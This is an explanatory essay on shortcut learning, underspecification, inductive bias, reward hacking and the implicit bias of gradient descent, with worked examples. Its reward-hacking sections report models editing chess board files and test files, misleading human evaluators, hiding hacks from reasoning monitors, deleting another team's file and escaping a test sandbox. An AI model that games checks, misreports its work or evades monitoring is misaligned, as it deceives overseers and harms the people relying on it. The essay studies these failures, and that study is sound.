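# Does gradient descent find the solution its designers intend?

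## Training, reward and the many solutions that fit

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, image classifiers and game-playing agents. A network's designers choose a score for how well it does on a set of training cases, and gradient descent improves that score through many small changes to the network. The designers usually also want the network to do the task in a particular way, including how it should handle cases outside the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this the intended solution in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

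A network can score well without having learned the intended solution. It may exploit a flaw in the scoring, or follow a different rule that matches the intended one on the training cases but not on later ones. People who work on AI safety disagree about how often this happens, and about whether the intended solution is in some sense the natural one for training to find.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

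A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions. The network combines an input, such as an image or a passage of text, with its parameters through simple arithmetic, layer after layer, to produce an output. The parameters determine which output the network gives for each input, and training is the search for parameters that give good outputs.

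The search needs a measure of how bad the present outputs are, and that measure is the loss. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

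new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes the same rule as w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the parameters, η for the step size and L for the loss.

A network with a single parameter illustrates the rule. Suppose it multiplies its input by w, and the only training example has input 2 and right answer 6. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2w − 6)² and its gradient is 8w − 24. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w up to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, which gives the right answer. Real training updates all the parameters at once and estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which is why it is commonly called stochastic gradient descent. The designers'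 purpose affects the calculation only through the loss on those examples.

In supervised learning, the designers supply a right answer for every training input. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes an attempt, and a grader, which may be a person, a program that runs tests or another model, scores the attempt with a number called the reward. Training then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable. This shapes the model's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A reward carries less information than a right answer because it scores the attempt without showing what the model should have done. An attempt that earns a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend is therefore reinforced as much as one that earns the same reward in the intended way.

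### The order of training in a language model

Language models go through both kinds of learning. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their parameters start out random, and the model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is still poorly suited to most practical uses.

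Developers next fine-tune the base model on chosen pairs of prompts and responses. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this step as encouraging traits such as following instructions. Reinforcement learning comes last, in two main forms. When quality is a matter of taste, developers ask people which of two responses is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward comes from the check. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 outlines the same order, with pretraining followed by substantial further training towards an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

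The model can already do a lot before reinforcement learning starts, and what it can do limits what rewards can teach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this last stage, says that reinforcement learning shapes existing abilities rather than creating new ones, because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

### Six tests for a prime number

Suppose a designer wants a program that recognises prime numbers, and tests it on 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The right answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes, no, and at least three different programs would give them.

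| Rule in the program | Tests 3 to 8 | Answer for 2 | Answer for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it prime? | all correct | yes | no |
| Is it odd? | all correct | no | yes |
| A table of the six answers | all correct | no entry | no entry |

All three have a perfect score, so the score can't be used to choose between them. The designer may notice the problem and add 9 to the tests, with the answer no. That rules out "odd", but a table with seven entries passes all seven tests. So does "odd and not 9", which still gets 2 and 15 wrong. If the designer adds 15 as well, "odd, but neither 9 nor 15" passes every test.

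Each test rules out only half of the remaining rules. A rule for the twenty numbers from 2 to 21 is a list of twenty yes-or-no answers, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules. The six tests fix six of the answers and leave 2¹⁴, or 16,384, rules with a perfect score. Adding 9 as a test leaves 8,192. Only a test of all twenty numbers would leave a single rule, and most tasks worth training a network for have no complete list of cases to test. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) makes this point about deployed models, since what counts as acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings at the time, and no training procedure can list all of those in advance.

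Neural networks can represent even the odder rules. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Large networks can also reach zero error on training data with random labels, where there is nothing to learn except the individual labels.

The usual safeguard is to hold back some cases from training and test on those. This catches the table, which has no entries for them, but not "odd" if the held-back cases come from the same source as the training cases and that source never yields 2 or 9. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data, and compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than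 equations. They repeatedly trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying little more than the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes things like the starting parameters. In every field, models that did equally well on held-back data performed differently on tests of other properties.

In a newer experiment, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) pretrained 278 small language models on the same statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Each model was then fine-tuned to work out angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The median model was right on 89% of new examples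 of that kind, but accuracy on examples that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50% across the models. These were six-layer networks in an artificial world, so the figures do not carry over to commercial models, but in this experiment the same training data produced models that handled mixed examples very differently.

### Inductive bias

If many rules fit the data equally well, something besides the data must determine which one training returns. This is called inductive bias. In a 1995 article, Gordon and desJardins start from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Quintin Pope, in a review of research on gradient descent, applies the term to anything that makes a training process favor some kinds of model over others. Pope finds many such influences, including even the fact that gradient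 descent moves in separate steps rather than continuously.

Some biases rule out certain solutions entirely. AISafety.info gives the example of a person who records their energy level for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines to predict the rest. The resulting graph is tolerable between the points but falls forever beyond them. No amount of extra data would help, because this method cannot produce a curve that keeps rising and falling.

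Other biases favor some solutions without ruling out the rest. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these soft inductive biases and illustrates them with a high-degree polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …. The loss is the error on the data plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and this penalty grows steeply with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, infinitely many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but they all have a higher penalty than the line. Training therefore settles on the line, though the same polynomial could still fit curved data.

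Every learner needs some such bias, as the primes example shows. Of the 16,384 rules that pass the six tests, exactly half give yes for 11 and half give no, and the same holds for every other untested number. If each rule were equally likely to be right, no method of learning from the six tests could beat a coin toss on the untested numbers. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) recounts a version in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems.

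Learners do better than a coin flip in practice because the problems people care about are not drawn at random from all possible problems. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data have short descriptions, unlike almost all random labellings, and that neural networks also favour patterns with short descriptions. This match explains much of deep learning's success. It gives less assurance that a network will learn the intended rule on any particular task, since "odd" is at least as short a description as "prime" and passes the same six tests.

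### What it means to have learned the intended solution

Someone who reports that a network learned the intended solution may mean only that it behaves correctly in training, as the program that tests for oddness does. This is the weakest version of the claim, and the training score measures nothing more.

A stronger claim is that the network behaves correctly on every input it could meet, including 2 and 9. Geirhos and colleagues include this in their definition of the intended solution, which must also work on test data that differ systematically from the training data. The strongest claim adds that the network behaves correctly for the intended reasons. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to have learned to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and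 they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

The reasons behind a system's behaviour matter mainly because nobody can test it in every situation. As the rats show, a wrong reason usually leads to wrong behaviour somewhere, so complete testing would usually expose it. A designer who wants primes sorted from other numbers need not care which of several correct methods the program uses. But a language model may give accurate answers because they are accurate, or because its grader rewards them, and the two policies look the same until the grader makes a mistake. Levine concludes that predicting a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which algorithm training found, which can't be determined from the loss.

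### Three ways to miss it

Whether gradient descent finds the intended solution depends on three separate questions. One is whether the intended solution scores highest. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photographs, so a network that relied on the ink could outscore one that relied only on the skin. Successful training then leads away from the intended solution, and more photographs of the same kind do not help. Rewarding something other than the task has the same effect.

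Fine-tuning can miss a better solution that the network is able to represent. Yang and Park also pretrained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. In 30 attempts at fine-tuning, none of these models exceeded 20% accuracy on the mixed examples, and supplying the missing relations after pretraining did not fix the problem. Yet when Yang and Park trained such a model to copy the internal representation of one trained on both groups together, its accuracy on mixed examples rose well above chance.

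When several solutions score equally well in training, inductive bias may not favour the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape and location both gave perfect scores, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have used location, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over the image. Placing the shapes randomly in the training images would also have ruled out location, but a network could still have succeeded by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

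## When the reward is only a proxy for the task

A reward can draw training away from the task, as the doctors' ink did in the skin-lesion photographs. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want from a program, so they reward something they can measure, such as passed tests, game points or a reviewer's approval. This substitute is called a proxy reward, and reward hacking means scoring well on it without doing the intended task. More generally, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about targets for monetary policy in 1975.

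### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave a precise definition in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J_T(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_P(π) for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_P(π′) > J_P(π) and J_T(π′) < J_T(π)

The proxy is unhackable if the set contains no pair of policies π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

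Suppose a robot can clean a kitchen, worth 2 to its owner, and a hall, worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has four policies, and no switch between them raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it can also clean a room on only some days, such a switch exists, which makes the proxy hackable. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the hall on 40% of days averages 1.4 on the proxy and 2.4 on the true reward. Switching to always cleaning the hall and cleaning the kitchen on half the days raises the proxy to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 2.

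Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is usually hackable. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Otherwise, some policy can be changed to do slightly less of what the proxy undervalues and slightly more of what it overvalues, which raises its proxy reward and lowers its true reward.

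The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will make it or that it would do much harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two reference values for measuring the harm in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Baseline value is what the world is worth to the designer if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, typically far lower, is what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly below baseline value. A catastrophe brings it much of the way down to orthogonal value, undoing what earlier human effort achieved. A coding agent that fakes a passing test usually leaves it near baseline value, with the software no better than before.

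### Rewards for progress

Designers sometimes create a hackable proxy while trying to make a task easier to learn. If a reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained program may never reach it, so designers add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

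An agent can keep collecting reward by repeating a loop whenever it gains reward for progress and loses none for undoing it. Suppose a walker starts 10 steps from a goal worth 20 points and earns 1 extra point for every step towards it. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, which is the usual way of favouring earlier rewards. Stepping forward and back forever is then worth about 50.3 points, compared with about 27.8 for walking straight to the goal.

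In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for a move from s to s′ the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, 0.99 in the example. If the walker's potential is minus its distance from the goal, the first step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the step back costs 0.90. Added up with the discount, the extra rewards come to exactly 10 both for the walker that goes straight to the goal and for the one that paces forever. Only the walker that arrives also collects the prize.

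This works because consecutive terms cancel. The potential gained on entering a state is lost on leaving it, so if the potential is zero wherever the task can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes which policies are best. Their method preserves the ranking given by the designer's original reward, so if that reward was a poor proxy for the task, its flaws remain.

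### Hacks, errors and unclear instructions

Some failures are ordinary errors rather than hacks. When a coding agent makes a mistake and fails its tests, it gets less reward, so further training discourages the mistake, whereas it would strengthen a hack. The distinction is less clear when a faulty program passes because the tests check too little. The agent may pass by luck the first time, but training can then lead it to write such programs regularly.

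In goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct, but the learned rule fails on new cases, as with the "odd" program from the primes example. More correctly marked tests can weed out such a rule, whereas more cases from a flawed grader only reinforce a hack.

It is harder to tell whether a system is hacking when its instructions are unclear. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system follows the letter of an instruction but defeats its purpose. In a well-known test, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

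It is unclear whether that is cheating or a reasonable reading of "win". *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a similar test on GPT-6 Astra, with a prompt that announced an evaluation of "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games without disclosing it. Hoang then added a file defining the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning. In the next five games, the model never used the engine and lost every time. Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to zero out of five is too large to be chance. At least some of the apparent hacking therefore depended on the loose phrase "your ability", though that looseness does less to excuse the model's failure to disclose the engine.

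### Three points from a flawed grader

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 tasks and, on 30 of them, rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one. A policy that always answers correctly then gets credit for 970 tasks, while one that predicts and gives the answer the grader will accept gets credit for all 1,000.

| Policy | On 970 tasks | On the other 30 | Proxy reward | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
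| Intended | right, accepted | right, rejected | 97% | 100% |
| Predicts the grader | right, accepted | wrong, accepted | 100% | 97% |

Whether training finds the missing three points depends first on whether the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. If the 30 tasks all involve leap years and the answer key gives every year 365 days, a short rule covers them and also works on new tasks. If the mistakes are scattered typing errors in the key, the policy can only memorise them, which doesn't raise its reward on new tasks. If the grader makes mistakes at random on each attempt, the policy has nothing to learn from them.

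The model must also produce the accepted answer by chance before training can reinforce it. If the model gives that answer once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts at the task has a 47% chance of containing it. If the model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%.

Once an attempt gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts, it can have an outsized effect on training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the policy reliably solves the 970 fairly marked tasks, every attempt at them scores 1, so none beats the average and these tasks stop contributing to the update. On the other 30, every attempt scores 0 until one gives the accepted wrong answer. In a group of eight, that attempt scores 7/8 above the average of 1/8. From then on, all the remaining training signal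 comes from the grader's mistakes. Designers can still stop training early or penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, and either may keep the policy from learning the wrong answers that would earn it the last three percentage points.

Graders that wrongly accept bad work create another problem, because a model can raise its score by faking tasks it can't yet solve. A model that can honestly solve only 60% of the tasks scores 60%, and faking the rest would raise that to 100%. The intended policy would also score 100%, but the model can't yet carry it out, so the hack only has to score higher than the model's current honest work.

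### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Given 2, 5 and 6, for example, it can reach 32 with 5 × 6 + 2. The model can edit two files, one containing the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem, and the researchers used it only for measurement, not for training. They counted an attempt as a hack when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0. An honest mistake fails the test, so it doesn't count as a hack.

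They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Two learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the arithmetic instead, although tampering with the files would have earned them full marks every time.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues prepared the models in a common way, by fine-tuning them on examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They followed standard practice and kept only the examples that passed the test, which included the successful cheats. These made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

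After this preparation, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then made some of them hack much more often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been honest without the preparation, ended up hacking in 96% of its attempts when it always chose its most likely output. In several models, true performance fell as hacking rose, so hacks were replacing honest solutions as well as failed attempts. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, had a hacking rate near zero throughout.

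The examples seem to have made the hack likely enough for reinforcement learning to find. They also influenced its form. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test to pass everything, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. In a further experiment with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, three small models all began hacking later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. These experiments used small models and a deliberately simple game. Locking the test file would have stopped much of the hacking, though Khalifa and colleagues point to reports of the same kind of tampering in companies' own training environments.

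### Persuasion and silence

Human evaluators are harder to protect from tampering than a test file. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examines what happens when the reward tracks human approval. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy.

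Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to deceive, the reading model invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the checks the evaluators thought of. The evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but the training had made their job harder.

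Penalties can go wrong in the same way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before its answer. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention, which a monitor relying on open admissions would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence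 that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The first run was small and separate from any production model, and nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning at the end. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Less direct pressure can also affect the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study of open models, found that a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour led models to hack the reward while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem.

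### Reward hacking in current models

The most direct figures for late 2026 come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

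| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real, and they appear between models released within months of each other. The models aren't trained during these tests, so the results measure behavior produced by each company's earlier training. The tests also count crossing a boundary as cheating, which is a broader definition than fooling a grader.

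Serious cases can occur even when the average is low. Faisal also recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

A human or AI judge counting hacks may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, but the count covers only the planted ones.

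### Stronger optimisers and better graders

A common worry is that the gap between proxy and true reward widens as models become more capable. Statistics alone would explain some of this. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then when a chosen answer scores above average, on average half of the excess comes from quality and half from error. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore widens the gap but still improves quality. A more serious possibility is that quality begins to fall.

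Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found such falls in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one simulation, an AI-controlled car had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge the car, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The behavior changed abruptly as the networks grew, so tests on smaller ones would have given no warning of it.

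Other evidence suggests that greater capability does not by itself increase reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it as graders. As policies trained against these smaller graders, their scores from the large model rose and later fell. The fall was no worse for larger policies than for smaller ones, while larger graders and more grading data allowed more improvement before the fall. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companies changed much else between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate capability, but it shows that a more capable model need not hack more. Greater ability helps a model both do the task and find loopholes, and the grader determines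 which earns more reward.

This argument for better graders is strong in some fields. Khalifa and colleagues note that in mathematics, comparing a final answer with the known one is nearly the same as the real objective and leaves almost no loophole. Checks on agent tasks leave more. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested three leading models on 1,860 tasks. The models were told to pass the checks without solving the tasks, and they could not see the checks' code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This measures how many tasks have checks that models can exploit, not how often models exploit them without being told to, but a long training run gives a model many chances to try.

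Adding an AI judge helps only to a limited extent on long tasks. In Meta's HackBench test, a model reads 169 records of AI agents doing research, averaging 264 commands each, and has to pick out the commands in which the agent cheated, usually just one per record. 杨 (2026) reported in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cheats and false alarms. Most of the records contain cheats that the researchers inserted by hand, and newer models may do better. But a judge at that level would reward some hacks and penalise some honest work, so it would have the same problem as the flawed grader of the 1,000 tasks. If that grader made 3 mistakes instead of 30, the intended policy would still come second, with 99.7%, but the hack would gain a tenth as much and training would have fewer chances to find it.

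## How gradient descent picks one solution when several fit

Geirhos and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out whether their network would tell stars from moons by shape or by location. For some simple models, a short calculation shows which solution gradient descent will pick. The simplest of these is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results.

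### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training input is x = (1, 3), with an intended feature of size 1 and a proxy feature of size 3, and the right output is 1. The proxy appears with the intended feature in training but may not do so later. The model outputs w₁ + 3w₂, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The designers want (1, 0), which uses only the intended feature, but (0, 1/3), which uses only the proxy, fits equally well, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two.

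Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches one of these solutions. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 3), so each step changes the proxy's weight three times as much as the intended feature's. The weights grow in the ratio 1 to 3 until the output is 1, at (0.1, 0.3). The proxy then contributes 0.9 of the output and the intended feature 0.1. On the conflicting input (1, −3), where the designers still want 1, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign because the proxy contributes more than the intended feature.

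If the proxy has size k instead, the learned weights are (1, k) / (1 + k²), and the output on the conflicting input (1, −k) is (1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

| Size of proxy | Learned weights | Output when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| 10 | (0.01, 0.10) | −0.98 |

Shrinking the proxy from 3 to 1/3 makes the model rely more on the intended feature than on the proxy, even though both features carry the same information as before. Recording the proxy in different units would be enough to cause this change.

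### The smallest weights that fit

The example illustrates a general result about linear regression with too few training examples to determine the weights. If gradient descent on the squared error starts with all weights at zero and takes steps small enough to converge, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). The norm is about 0.32 for (0.1, 0.3), 0.33 for (0, 1/3) and 1 for (1, 0). A large feature needs only a small weight to produce a given output, so the smallest-norm solution relies more on large features.

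*Fit without fear* (2021) gives a short proof. Every gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. Any other exact fit equals the learned weights w plus some nonzero vector u. Since both fits give the same training outputs, u is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w. By Pythagoras, the other fit has squared norm |w|² + |u|², which is larger than |w|². *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the argument also covers stochastic gradient descent, because a step on one example still adds a multiple of that example's input.

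The proof depends on the starting point. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) derives that, in linear regression, training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the two-feature model starts from (1, 0), its error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. If it starts from (a, 0), it ends at (0.1 + 0.9a, 0.3 − 0.3a), and its output on the conflicting input is 1.8a − 0.8. That output follows the intended feature whenever a is above 4/9. A suitable starting point can lead to any exact fit, according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021). Fine-tuning a language model is more like starting from (a, 0) than from zero, since pretraining has already set the weights.

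### When one example in a hundred conflicts

The obvious remedy is to include some conflicting cases in training. Suppose 1% of the inputs are (1, −3) with target 1, and the rest are (1, 3) as before. An exact fit now needs both w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and only the intended solution, (1, 0), satisfies both. Gradient descent converges to it, but slowly.

We can see how slowly by taking half the average squared error as the loss and writing e = w − (1, 0) for the gap between the current weights and the exact fit. The gradient is He, where the matrix H has rows (1, 2.94) and (2.94, 9). The 1 and the 9 are the average squares of the two features, and 2.94 is their average product, 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 3. With step size η, each step changes e to e − ηHe.

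H has two perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, in which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor of stretching is the eigenvalue λ, and each training step multiplies the part of e in that direction by 1 − ηλ. The two eigenvalues add up to 1 + 9 = 10, and their product is 1 × 9 − 2.94² = 0.3564. They therefore solve

λ² − 10λ + 0.3564 = 0

which gives λ ≈ 9.96 and λ ≈ 0.036.

The large eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, 3.05), which is nearly the common input, so the error on common inputs disappears quickly. The small eigenvalue belongs to the direction (3.05, −1). Moving the weights in this direction shifts weight from the proxy to the intended feature but barely changes the output on common inputs. The error along this direction therefore distinguishes the two rules, and it shrinks about 280 times more slowly.

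With a step size of 0.1, the first step from zero takes the weights to (0.1, 0.294) and cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.03. The output on the conflicting input is then −0.78, and it takes 163 steps to become positive and about 800 to reach 0.9. A designer who stopped when the training error looked low would get the proxy rule, even though the training data rule it out. Larger steps can't fix this, because a step size above about 0.2 makes the fast part of the error grow instead of shrink. More conflicting examples help. Raising their share of the data to 10% cuts the ratio of the fast rate to the slow rate from about 280 to 29.

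### Logistic loss and the widest margin

Designers usually train classifiers with a different loss, the logistic loss. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and m is y times the model's output, so m is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. If the data are separable, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights lowers the loss without changing any classification, because the classifications depend only on the direction of the weights. Training therefore makes the weights grow without limit.

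Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction that is. They proved that for linear models

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t counts the steps, ŵ is the smallest-norm list of weights that gives every example m ≥ 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Once m is large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary outweigh all the others, and they end up fixing its direction.

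In the two-feature example this direction is (1, 3), so the model again relies more on the proxy. Starting at (1, 0) no longer preserves the intended solution, because the logistic loss there is 0.31 rather than zero and training keeps adding multiples of (1, 3) to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the model misclassifies (1, −3) after eight steps. Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for every starting point, so under this loss no starting point can keep the model at the intended solution permanently.

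If the training set contains even one conflicting example, the input (1, −3) labelled +1, the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 0). Gradient descent then converges towards using only the intended feature, but it may take very many steps to get close. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

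This slow drift is one reason to keep training after the training error is nearly zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between the 400th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero, and the error on photographs held back from training fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. But the loss on the held-back photographs rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights made the network assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

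The result also depends on the exact training method. Adam is a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In Soudry and colleagues' test, it reached zero training error but produced a different separator.

### Learning in stages

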